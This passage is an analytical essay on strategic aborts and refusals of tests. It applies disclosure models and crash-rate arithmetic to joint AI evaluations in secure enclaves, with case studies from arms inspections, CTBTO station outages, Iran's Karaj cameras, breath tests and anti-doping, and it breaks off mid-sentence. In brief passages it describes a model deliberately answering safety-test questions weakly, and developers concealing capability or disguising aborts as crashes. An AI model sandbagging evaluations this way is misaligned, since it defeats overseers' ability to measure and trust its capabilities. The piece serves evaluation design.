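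Reluctance to reveal secrets adds to the problem. Suppose that releasing any result harms a developer as much as losing 0.05 points, perhaps because the score hints at how it trained its model. With a 1 per cent crash rate, the cutoff rises from 0.09 to about 0.15, and the share of missing results rises from 10 to 16 per cent. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines this kind of harm with Dye's uncertainty in a more general model, and finds that a cutoff exists for every level of harm.

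Jung and Kwon also described one way strategic silence can be exposed. If investors learn bad news from another source, a manager who has been hiding slightly less bad news will want to release it, which reveals that the manager had it all along. Similarly, a developer that had hidden a score of 0.08 might release it after a leak convinced everyone that the true score was 0.02.

### What the tested party knew when it stopped

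The crash model assumes the developer has seen its score. An abort can reveal only what the person who chose it already knew, so when it happens matters a lot.

In the pass/fail example, suppose that 10 per cent of developers are violators and that 2 per cent of runs crash. If developers have no idea how their models will do, they can't base a decision to stop on the result, so a missing result leaves the probability of a violation at 10 per cent. If each developer has an in-house test that flags 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant developers, and every flagged developer aborts, a missing result raises the probability to about 43 per cent. If developers see the real result before anyone else, and every violator aborts, the probability rises to about 85 per cent.

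A party may also decline a test early on because it prefers not to know the result, or not to pay for the test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) compares evidence gathering that observers can see with gathering that they can't. When they can see it, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies and expectations that gives nobody a reason to change course) in which the party gathers no evidence. Observers have no reason to think worse of the party for this, because it is not hiding anything. When the party can gather evidence in secret, and proving what it has found is cheap enough, it can learn everything and reveal only the good results.

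A government usually knows what is in its own military compound, so turning inspectors away is like aborting a test after seeing the score, even though the inspection has not started. A developer that has already run similar questions on its own copy of the model is in nearly the same position.

Partway through a run, a party may have only a rough idea of the result. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that the cutoff argument still works if the party's best estimate replaces the true score. Suppose a developer's estimates are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of 0 to 1, and it must decide whether to abort from its estimate alone. At a crash rate of 1 per cent, 10 per cent of runs still end without a result, but the cutoff is now about 0.30. Just as many developers abort, but each abort reveals less about the true score because the developer knew less about it.

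How much a missing result reveals depends on who receives the score first. Suppose the developer hosts the enclave and receives the score before the evaluator does. The developer can then read the score and switch off the machine before the evaluator receives it. If the enclave sends the score to both at once, the developer has to decide whether to switch off the machine using only its in-house estimate, so a missing result is weaker evidence against it.

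### Choosing a test that may return nothing

A tested party may be able to influence which test it takes. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who initially knows no more about an asset than the buyers do. The seller privately chooses one of several tests, each of which has some chance of returning no result, and can always pretend that the test returned none. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses a result.

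DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller picks the test for which silence looks worst, which they call the minimum principle. Suppose buyers believed that the seller had taken an unreliable test. They would pay a fairly good price for an asset without a result, because frequent failures would excuse silence. The seller could then secretly take a reliable test, disclose the result if it was good, and collect that fairly good price if it was bad. Buyers can foresee this, so the only belief they can maintain is that the seller took the test that makes silence most damaging. A more accurate and reliable test always makes silence at least as damaging.

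In the worked example, an asset is either good or bad, and the test gives a noisy measurement but fails 2 per cent of the time. Buyers who hear nothing conclude that the asset has a 19.4 per cent chance of being good. If good and bad assets are equally common, the seller is silent about 12 per cent of the time, so only about one silence in six comes from a failed test. The simpler formula, √c, where c is the failure rate, gives a silence rate of 14 per cent, which is close considering how different the scores are.

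But they also find that a seller gains nothing from giving detailed information about results that are clearly good, so sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests if these are cheaper or more reliable. Without regulation, sellers also set the pass mark too low to give buyers the most useful information, which a regulator could improve by setting a higher minimum.

In a joint evaluation, the developer and the evaluator agree on the test beforehand. The developer can't secretly switch to another one, so most of the pressure towards reliable tests disappears. A developer that expects a bad score might even prefer a machine known to crash, because observers treat a missing result as a score of 0.17 when the crash rate is 4 per cent, almost twice the figure at 1 per cent. An evaluator should therefore be wary of a developer that insists on unreliable equipment. Conversely, DeMarzo and colleagues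 find that sellers with good private information can distinguish themselves by choosing tests that are harder to pass.

### When a refusal suggests that there are no weapons

All of these models assume that the tested party wants to look as good as possible. States don't always want this, and Saddam Hussein probably didn't when he wanted Iran to remain unsure about Iraq's weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this motive, with Iraq as one of its examples.

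In the model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, which is expensive and may fail. It then chooses whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that does not want war, a hawk that attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy," in the model's terms, and might share the weapons with terrorists.

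An unarmed leader has reason to refuse inspection, because admitting inspectors would invite an opportunist to attack. An armed leader may also refuse. Showing off the weapons might deter an attack, but the big power could take it as a sign that the leader is crazy and attack to keep the weapons out of terrorists' hands. In one equilibrium, both armed and unarmed leaders refuse, so a refusal doesn't reveal whether a leader is armed.

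In another equilibrium, armed leaders admit inspectors to deter an attack and unarmed leaders refuse. A refusal then proves that the state has no weapons. The ratio of the armed leaders' refusal rate to the unarmed leaders' is zero, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the state is armed falls to zero. A refusal can therefore be evidence for or against weapons, depending on what each side expects of the other.

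Baliga and Sjöström also claim, more surprisingly, that ambiguity can make both sides better off. They focus on cases where even an ordinary leader would try to acquire weapons if everyone could see whether the state had them, because a state known to be unarmed would be exposed to attack. Ambiguity gives such a leader some protection without weapons, so the leader may not need to acquire them. If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power does better without inspections.

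If weapons are cheaper, ambiguity prevents less investment in them, and some opportunists would prefer inspections. Doves and hawks never gain from inspections in this model, because only opportunists would act differently on the results. The small power may also lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will attack it when they would have left it alone if they had known it was armed.

This is a useful warning against assuming that more inspection is always safer, but it depends on the big power being unable to promise believably that it will leave an unarmed state alone. If it could, an unarmed leader would have much less reason to refuse. We can also learn little from the model about treaties whose members mainly want to reassure one another.

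A developer that wanted investors or rivals to overestimate its model might similarly refuse a test of dangerous capabilities because the model would do badly. The missing result would then be evidence of a weak model.

### Do observers distrust silence enough?

People may not reason as carefully as the observers in these models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a two-player game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

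With complete unravelling, senders would show every number from 2 to 5, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1. Senders in the experiment did show high numbers and hide low ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they received repeated feedback. If senders hid every 1 and 2, for example, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, so a receiver who ignored the sender's motive and guessed the middle of the range, 3, would be 1.5 too high on average.

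Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to guess, and their answers were accurate on average. How much senders withheld also depended strongly on those expectations, which suggests that they were knowingly exploiting a real weakness in the receivers.

In the crash model, many more results go missing when observers are too trusting. With a crash rate of 1 per cent, fully sceptical observers treat a missing result as a score of 0.09, and 10 per cent of runs produce no result. If they treated it as 0.25 instead, every developer scoring below 0.25 would abort, and about 26 per cent of results would be missing. Their true average score would be only 0.14. If observers assumed that every abort was an innocent crash and gave it the average score of 0.5, about half of all results would be missing.

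Professional inspectors and intelligence analysts may well be more suspicious than players in a laboratory, and the analysts who misjudged Iraq before 2003 were too suspicious. But the finding about feedback matters for them too. Receivers in the experiment could learn from one round to the next, whereas inspectors took almost two decades to find the fuel for Syria's reactor. Joint AI evaluations could give observers much more practice, if someone eventually finds out what the missing scores were.

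## Can a crash be told from a deliberate abort?

The crash model assumes that everyone knows how often runs crash and that nobody outside can tell a crash from a strategic abort. The second assumption is nearly true for a single run in an enclave, because whoever operates the machine can stop it in ways that look exactly like a fault. Outsiders can better tell the two apart if they know how often such machines normally fail, if the parties repeat the test, or if outsiders can watch what the tested party does afterwards.

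### What the operator still controls

The chip encrypts an enclave's memory, but the enclave still depends on the computer's operator for electricity, processor time and a network connection. AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others. Singh says in *SEV-SNP Overview*, an AMD presentation, that it protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The hypervisor, the software that divides the real computer among the virtual ones, still controls resources and scheduling. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, describes the same limit for Nvidia's chips: "the host can always crash the system".

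An operator can end a run without breaking the encryption by cutting the power, withholding processor time from the virtual machine, or unplugging the network just before the score is sent. The evaluator then receives nothing, just as it would if a power supply failed, the hypervisor froze or a cable broke. Attestation can't show whether the cause was deliberate, because a machine that is off can't sign a report.

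*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) describes this mathematically. In its model, the host operates the enclave with two commands, one that installs a program and one that runs it on an input. The chip signs the output and hands it to the host. The host can't alter the output without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold the output or never issue the next command.

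They then ask whether two parties can use such chips to get a result *fairly*, so that neither can read it and leave the other without it. They show that this is impossible in general unless the chips have clocks that the host cannot tamper with, because whoever gets the output first can stop before the other gets it.

If both sides have chips with trusted clocks, each side's enclave can compute the score but hold it back until a release time far in the future. The two enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the time until release. If the developer goes silent when its own enclave is eight minutes from releasing the score, the evaluator's enclave will release it within about sixteen minutes.

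If a developer stops responding early in this exchange, both sides wait practically forever, so the method does not guarantee a score. But it prevents the developer from seeing a bad score and then withholding it from the evaluator.

The drawback of Pass and colleagues' protocol is that both enclaves do the whole computation, so the rival would have an encrypted copy of the model on its own premises. Researchers have reported that attackers with physical access to a motherboard may be able to defeat SEV-SNP's protections. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix, because such attacks are outside its threat model. A developer might reasonably prefer risking an unfair abort to giving a rival that copy.

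Changing the order of release can still help when there is only one suitable machine. Pass and colleagues describe a coin-tossing protocol in which the enclave sends the coin to the remote party one round before showing it to the host, so the host can stop the toss but can't base that choice on the coin. An enclave on the developer's machine could likewise send the score to the evaluator first. But an evaluator who disliked a good score could then pretend that none had arrived.

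### What can end a run

| Cause | Who chose it | What might identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software fault | Nobody | An error code, a repair, the same fault in other jobs |
| Operator's stop | The host | A shutdown command in a log that the host doesn't control |
| Safety stop | Usually the evaluator | A warning, with a reason, sent before the stop |
| Sabotage | The rival or an outsider | Signs of a break-in; a question that crashes the program every time |
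| The model's own behaviour | Neither party | Declined or oddly weak answers; a tampered test environment |

Error codes don't settle whether a job crashed or was deliberately aborted. Nvidia's driver software records a numbered code when it detects certain faults, such as a GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) losing its connection. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures on a Korean training cluster, seven of which had no such code. *Mycroft* (2025) discusses "gray failures", in which a job halts with no obvious alert and the chips sit idle until somebody notices. A real crash may therefore leave no record, and a dishonest host could forge a record if it keeps the logs.

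People with full access to the machines usually find the cause of a crash. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) sorted 678 interruptions of a large training job at Meta by cause and left only seven as unknown. They also deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. A well-equipped developer that still can't explain its crash after a week should therefore arouse some suspicion. But a plausible explanation doesn't rule out a deliberate abort, because any operator could claim host maintenance or a system reboot, which Meta recorded as the cause of 80 of the 678 interruptions.

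If a missing result counts against the developer, the rival gains from a crash and has a motive for sabotage. It might not need to break in, because its questions and scoring code also run inside the enclave, and a question designed to exhaust the memory would end the run. The developer may have reviewed that code with parts blacked out. One safeguard would be to keep the encrypted inputs and later replay them on a public model, with both sides watching, to see whether the same question stops the run again.

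The model can also spoil a test without stopping it. If it deliberately gave weak answers to questions it recognised as a safety test, the run would end normally and produce a score, so nobody would look for a cause.

### How often machines fail by themselves

Companies that train large models publish failure counts, and these give a rough crash rate. The usual starting point is Meta's report on Llama 3, a model from 2024. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that makes 2,048 servers, and

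419 ÷ (2,048 × 54) = 0.0038.

An evaluation that uses eight GPUs for 24 hours occupies one server for one day. If servers fail at the rate they caused interruptions in Meta's cluster, about one such run in 264 (0.38 per cent) would crash. Newer figures are similar.

| Cluster | Published figure | Failures per server per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 419 in 54 days on about 2,048 servers | 0.38% |
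| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.23% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes on about 12,500 servers | 0.64% |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days on 63 servers | 0.49% |

The server counts for Meta's clusters assume eight GPUs per server. Meta's failure rate at 100,000 GPUs is almost three times its rate at 32,000, perhaps because a larger network adds its own faults.

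Maintenance also makes a large difference. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says a team cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, partly by excluding bad machines before training began. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, or about 0.07 to 0.17 per cent a day.

These numbers come from training, and evaluations could crash more or less often. A test on one server avoids most of the network faults that can stop a job spread over thousands. But its software is much less mature. Software bugs caused only 7 per cent of Meta's interruptions, but that was a recurring job whose engineers had plenty of time to fix them. A joint evaluation may combine two parties' code for the first time, with neither side allowed to read all of it. There seem to be no published crash rates for long evaluations inside enclaves, so any figure is partly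 a guess.

A crash rate of 3 per cent looks generous for a one-day test on one server, but it is about right for a six-day test. If a server fails on 0.5 per cent of days, the chance of at least one failure in six days is 1 − 0.995⁶, or 3 per cent. For a model that needs eight servers for one day, the chance would be almost 4 per cent.

Even an approximate crash rate is useful when many developers take the test. The square-root formula predicts that 6 per cent of runs will produce no result if developers are fully strategic. If that happens and the hardware crashes in only 0.4 per cent of runs, nearly all the missing results have some other cause, though the rate can't be used to identify which runs really crashed.

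### What repeated runs add

Suppose the two sides agree to run the same test five times, and each run independently has a 3 per cent chance of crashing. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so the chance of exactly three crashes is 10 × 0.03³ × 0.97². Adding the much smaller chances of four and five crashes gives a 0.00026 chance of at least three crashes, or about 1 in 4,000.

| Crash rate | One or more aborts in five runs | Two or more | Three or more |
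|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 118 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 10% | 2 in 5 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 117 |

At a crash rate of 3 per cent, one abort is very weak evidence of noncompliance, but three would be hard to explain by chance. By Bayes' rule, however, three aborts are strong evidence only if dishonest developers have that many much more often than honest ones.

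To hide its score completely, a developer would have to abort all five runs, since a single finished run reveals the score. Independent crashes would stop all five only about once in 41 million cases. But scores vary somewhat from run to run, so a developer could abort the worst one or two and let the better ones finish, and one or two failed runs would not look very strange.

The more serious difficulty is that crashes are often not independent. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. The system could restart a failed job automatically, typically after 11 minutes. Lablup studied 12 chains of these restarts, averaging six attempts each, and only four chains ended in success. The rest kept running into a problem that restarting did not fix. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from corrupted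 data and similar numerical errors to seven machines.

Suppose instead that 2 per cent of test set-ups have a fault that crashes every run, such as a driver that cannot handle the model's size, and that runs on the other set-ups crash 1 per cent of the time. The average crash rate is still 3 per cent, but the chance of losing three or more runs out of five rises from 1 in 3,900 to about 1 in 50. Almost every developer that loses three or more runs by accident will lose all five.

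Moving each run to a different server would guard against a faulty machine, but not against faulty software. To test the software, the parties could run a public model of about the same size in the same enclave. If the public model finishes twenty times in a row and the developer's model never finishes, the enclave is probably not the cause. The crashes might instead come from the developer's own code, or from a question that only its model answers at extreme length.

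### The radiation stations that went quiet

Treaty monitoring equipment has also stopped at suspicious moments. On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers, and radiation rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American researchers thought it very likely that a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor had blown up.

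The CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, collects data from stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, report that Russia had seven of these stations, which its Defence Ministry ran, and that five went offline after the explosion. According to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019), the two nearest stations stopped transmitting just before the particles were likely to arrive. The operators of those two stations, at Dubna and Kirov, reported "communication and network issues" (The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019)).

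*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) describes a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of one another. The calculation does not rule out a single accident, because one ministry ran all the stations and a fault in a shared network could have cut off several at once.

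The locations of the outages are better evidence, because a network fault would not be expected to follow the path of the radioactive cloud. The outages followed the cloud's expected path, and two stations away from that path kept working, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

Russia also changed its explanation. Officials first blamed a signal failure, and then the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "completely voluntary". This suggests that Russia stopped transmitting deliberately, because it would hardly need to defend its right to stop if the signal had failed.

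Some evidence suggested that the outages were not deliberate. By 20 August the stations at Peledui and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the data they had missed, according to a timeline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, who had linked the outages to the explosion, praised the Russian operators for cooperating. The late data show that the detectors at those two sites had kept working, but not whether a fault or a person had delayed the transmission.

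The silence was probably deliberate, but it probably did not hide a nuclear test, because an accidental reactor explosion is not a weapon test. Pollack suggests that Russia wanted to avoid embarrassment, or to keep foreigners from working out the engine's design from the mix of isotopes. Russia's weather service later published four of the isotopes found in Severodvinsk, which was enough to confirm that the accident involved nuclear fission but little more.

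### The missing recording from Karaj

The equipment at Nyonoksa seems to have been working, but at Karaj in Iran somebody destroyed some of the monitoring equipment. The IAEA had four cameras in a workshop there that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had stopped giving the Agency the recordings in February 2021 but agreed to let the cameras run and to store the data until the 2015 nuclear deal was restored.

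On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop. Iran took the cameras down and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) says that two looked intact, one was badly damaged and one was in pieces. The last camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and the IAEA noted in November that the remains did not contain even fragments of them.

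Iran insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the records. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Grossi called the unit's disappearance "very strange". An explosion could have destroyed the unit or thrown it somewhere nobody looked, so its absence alone doesn't prove that Iran removed it.

Iran's later decisions are harder to explain as accidents. In September it let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except the Karaj workshop, where it turned them away twice in October. It said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. That fear was understandable just after an attack, but Grossi offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras with inspectors present. In August the Agency had told Iran that new cameras must be working before production restarted. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites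 officials who told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had resumed work at Karaj and made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August.

Iran let the IAEA install new cameras in December. The following June, the IAEA concluded that it could not fully recover its continuity of knowledge of the parts Iran had made since February 2021, and that Iran might have made some at Karaj before the new cameras arrived. The attack may have caused the first loss of data, but Iran prolonged the gap by refusing access. Similarly, a developer whose machine has really crashed still chooses whether to preserve the logs, let the evaluator inspect the hardware and run the test again.

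### Three missed tests

The World Anti-Doping Code has a rule for absences that might be innocent. Leading athletes must name a place and a one-hour slot each day when testers can find them without warning. An athlete who is not there may have overslept or may be avoiding a test, and the tester can't know which. Three missed tests or failures to file accurate whereabouts, in any combination, within twelve months count as a violation, and nobody has to prove that the athlete took drugs. The ban is normally two years, with a minimum of one. An athlete who meets the tester and refuses to give a sample immediately commits a separate offence, which usually carries a longer ban.

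The arithmetic for missed drug tests is the same as for crashes. An athlete who faces five tests a year and accidentally misses 3 per cent of tests has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of missing three in a year. With ten tests a year, the chance rises to about 1 in 360, so a fixed limit of three is harsher on athletes who face more tests.

The rule also deals sensibly with absences that share a cause. After an athlete misses a test, another absence counts only if it comes after the athlete receives notice of the first. A broken doorbell therefore can't produce three missed tests in one week before the athlete has a chance to fix it. An evaluator could likewise give the developer time to find and repair a fault before counting another abort.

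The weakness is that an athlete who dopes can also use the first two absences, perhaps to let a drug clear from the body. A model does not change while its developer waits, and a fingerprint of its weights could confirm that the developer had returned with the same model. But if the developer only needed to hide a bad score until launch, two tolerated aborts might give it enough time.

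## Do penalties for refusing a test make people take it?

An athlete who refuses a drug test usually gets a longer ban than one who misses three tests. Whether the longer ban makes athletes give a sample depends on what they expect the sample to contain.

Call the cost of failing a test F, and the chance that a person will fail p. Let R stand for everything the person expects to lose by refusing, including the penalty, the suspicion it arouses, and any punishment if the truth comes out anyway. If nothing else matters to them, they will take the test when

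R ≥ p × F.

To make someone who is certain to fail take the test, the penalty for refusing must be at least as large as the penalty for failing. Someone unsure compares the penalty for refusing with the penalty for failing multiplied by their chance of failing. Suppose the penalty is 100 for failing and 40 for refusing. Anyone who thinks they have more than a 40 per cent chance of failing will refuse, and the test will mostly catch people who misjudged their chances. If the penalty for refusing rises to 70, people who put their chance of failing between 40 and 70 per cent will also take the test, but those who know they will fail will still refuse.

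A test can also harm someone who passes it. If the test would expose a secret worth S, the condition becomes R ≥ p × F + S. A compliant state that values the secrecy of its codebreaking unit at 60 would refuse inspectors if the penalty were 40, even though it would pass. If the penalty were 100, it would admit them and lose its secret. Managed access lowers S, so a smaller penalty is enough.

Legislators and regulators have tried many such penalties. The six below differ in what refusing leads to and in the excuses they allow.

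| Rule | What refusing leads to | What excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Breath tests in most US states | A suspended driving licence and, in some states, a fine or jail | Being unable to complete the test, for example because the instrument fails |
| Police questioning in England and Wales, from the 1994 Act | A court may draw "such inferences as appear proper" | The suspect could not reasonably have been expected to mention the fact |
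| Anti-doping tests | Normally a four-year ban | A "compelling justification" |
| US inspections of drug factories | The factory's drugs count as adulterated | A reasonable explanation |
| US inspections of foreign auditors | A ban on trading the audited company's shares in the United States | Nothing the company itself can do or say |
| Anti-dumping investigations | Officials use other facts, often worse for the firm | The firm cooperated as well as it could |

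### Breath tests in the United States

American police can ask a driver they suspect of being drunk to take a breath test. Under "implied consent" laws, using the road counts as agreeing to this, and nearly every state suspends the licence of a driver who refuses. But prosecutors find it harder to convict without a reading, so drivers who refuse may lose their licences but have a better chance in court.

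*Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005), a study for the federal road safety agency, found that refusal rates in 2001 ranged from 5 per cent of requested tests in California to 85 per cent in Rhode Island, with an average of 25 per cent. The study compared states with different laws.

| Feature of state law | Average refusal rate with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
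| Refusing is an offence | 17.6% | 26% |
| Extra punishment for very high readings | 26% | 22% |
| Suspended drivers can get a permit, for instance to drive to work | 28% | 23% |

All three differences are in the direction the penalty condition predicts, because the first feature makes the consequences of refusing harsher, the second makes the consequences of failing harsher, and the third makes the consequences of refusing milder. None of the differences is statistically significant, but a real effect of this size would be hard to detect with these data. Only seven of the states that made refusal an offence supplied usable figures, and their rates varied widely, from 5 per cent in California to 40 per cent in Ohio.

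Zwicker and colleagues interviewed lawyers, judges and police in five states. In Florida and Oklahoma, every driver was better off refusing. In Connecticut and Maryland, first offenders usually did better by taking the test, even if they failed. A first offender in Connecticut who failed could immediately get a permit to drive to work, and almost always had the criminal case dismissed after an alcohol education course. Yet first offenders made up 75 per cent of those who refused. Zwicker and colleagues attribute this to drivers not understanding the consequences, although officers in many states read the consequences aloud from a card.

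Later figures are hard to interpret because many states did not record every test request and some changed how they counted. Namuswe, Coleman and Berning (2014), in *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States*, put the average refusal rate for 2011 at 24 per cent, almost the same as ten years earlier. Florida had made a second refusal a crime by then, but its reported rate rose from 37 per cent in 2001 to 82 per cent in 2011. That rise may reflect changes in record-keeping more than changes in drivers' behaviour.

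It is also unclear how much refusing a test helps a driver in court. Jones and Nichols, in *Breath test refusals and their effect on DWI prosecutions*, found no clear relationship between refusing and being convicted at five local sites. Courts may have had enough other evidence, such as an officer's description of the driver. Or refusers may have been drunker than other drivers, and more of them would have been convicted had they taken the test. In Montgomery County, Texas, drivers who refused had an average blood alcohol level of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for those who complied and a legal limit of 0.08.

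The county could measure the refusers' blood because it had stopped relying on penalties alone. Under a "no refusal" programme, a judge is on call to issue a warrant for a blood sample whenever a driver declines the breath test. The refusal rate at the county's checkpoints fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to 10 per cent in 2010. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, reported a fall from 40 to 5 per cent after starting a similar programme. Neither place had a comparison group, and the police in both had an interest in reporting success. Still, these falls are far larger than the differences between states with lighter and heavier penalties.

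The penalty condition explains why warrants work so well. Under a warrant, a driver who refuses faces both the refusal penalty and the test, so R equals the penalty plus p × F, which is more than p × F if there is any penalty at all. States told Namuswe and colleagues that police should record a forced blood test as a refusal, because a clerk might otherwise file it as an ordinary test and give the driver the shorter suspension meant for people who cooperate.

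### Silence at English police stations

Before the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a suspect in England could refuse to answer police questions with little risk that a court would hold it against them. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, explains that section 34 of the Act lets a court draw an adverse inference when defendants rely at trial on a fact they didn't mention to the police but could reasonably have been expected to. Silence is still not an offence, and a court can't convict on the inference alone.

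The Home Office compared interviews at eight police stations before and after the change. A minister gave Parliament the early results (Hansard, 1996).

| Questions the suspect answered | 1993–94 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 84% |
| Some | 14% | 10% |
| None | 11% | 6% |

The share of suspects who answered nothing fell by almost half. *Right of Silence*, the final study by Bucke, Street and Brown, also found less reliance on silence, and most lawyers agreed that fewer defendants were declining to testify at trial. But suspects did not admit guilt more often, and conviction rates did not appear to change, according to the government's summary in Hansard's *Right to Silence* (2000).

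The courts held that a suspect who stays silent on a solicitor's advice has not necessarily acted reasonably, because otherwise any suspect could avoid the inference by asking a solicitor to advise silence. Solicitors responded by demanding more information about the case before the interview, and the police generally provided it. This may also have made suspects more willing to talk, so the inference may not account for the whole change.

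Nobody knows whether the effect lasted. A Home Office minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police Interrogation* (2025) that the department does not collect information on what suspects say in interviews.

### What guilty suspects say when silence is penalised

If suspects talked more but confessed no more often, most of the new answers must have been denials or explanations. Some were probably lies, which is the basis of the main objection to penalising silence. The economist Daniel Seidmann and the law professor Alex Stein made this objection in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000).

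A guilty suspect who doesn't want to confess can lie or stay silent. Lying is risky because the police may have evidence that contradicts the lie, so many guilty suspects will stay silent if silence carries no penalty. If a court counts silence against them, lying becomes more attractive, and the court hears more false stories alongside the true ones told by innocent people.

Suppose the police question 50 guilty and 50 innocent suspects, and all the innocent ones truthfully deny the crime. If 40 of the guilty stay silent and 10 lie, the court hears 60 denials, of which 50, or 83 per cent, are true. If the law then penalises silence, and only 10 of the guilty stay silent while 40 lie, the court hears 90 denials, of which only 56 per cent are true. A court that reasons well must now give each denial less credit. This does the most harm to innocent suspects who have nothing to support their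 stories, even though they would have spoken without the penalty.

The English results fit the first half of this argument, since fewer people stayed silent and admissions did not rise. They don't establish the second half. Nobody counted how many of the new answers were false. The conviction rate held steady, so there is no sign that courts began to disbelieve innocent people, but the mix of people convicted could have changed.

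The objection does not apply to a breath test, because a drunk driver cannot deceive the instrument. If a penalty persuades more drunk drivers to take the test, more drivers will fail it, and a pass will still be equally strong evidence that a driver is sober.

It does apply if tested parties can alter what the test measures. A state that is afraid to refuse might clean out its factory before inspectors arrive, and an athlete might hand over someone else's urine. False passes make honest passes less credible, just as false denials make honest denials less credible. An AI developer can't forge the score that an enclave signs, but it could swap the model for a safer one or train the model to answer dangerous questions badly. A fingerprint of the weights would expose a swap, but concealed ability is much harder to detect, so a heavy penalty for refusing AI tests could well produce more false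 passes.

One remedy, used in anti-doping rules, is to punish faking a test at least as severely as refusing it, so that people deterred from refusing don't cheat instead.

### Anti-doping tests and the case of Sun Yang

Most international sports follow the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*. Under Article 2.3, an athlete commits a violation by evading a test, or by "refusing or failing to submit to Sample collection without compelling justification". The normal ban is four years, the same as for deliberately taking a steroid. It falls to two years if an athlete who failed to give a sample can show that the failure was unintentional.

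Equal bans satisfy the penalty condition. Even an athlete certain to test positive gains nothing by refusing, and one who hopes the drug has left the body is better off taking the test. For some drugs, refusing brings a much longer ban than failing. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, an athlete who used cocaine out of competition for reasons unrelated to sport gets a two-month ban. Refusing the test would still normally bring a four-year ban.

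Tampering with a test also carries a four-year ban. Under the 2027 Code, an athlete who tampers with the process to escape another charge, such as a positive test, serves the two bans one after the other. An athlete who fakes evidence after testing positive for a steroid therefore risks eight years.

It is harder to say how well these penalties work. According to WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violation (ADRV) Report* (2023), anti-doping organisations collected 149,758 samples in 2020, and athletes committed 238 violations that were not based on a positive test. These included refusals, missed tests, tampering and trafficking, so there were fewer than two refusals for every thousand samples.

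This rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher rate among drivers, a quarter of whom refuse a breath test, because police ask only drivers they already suspect, while most athletes who face a test have nothing to hide. A fairer comparison uses only athletes who broke the rules. They committed 910 violations, and refusals made up less than 26 per cent of these, because the 238 cases that include refusals also cover many other offences. These figures can't establish that guilty athletes refuse less often than drunk drivers.

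The case of Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer with three Olympic titles, shows the limits of the "compelling justification" excuse. In September 2018, testers came to Sun's home for blood and urine samples. Sun gave blood but then refused to let the testers take the sample away, objecting that they lacked proper identification. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reports that somebody smashed a vial of the blood with a hammer.

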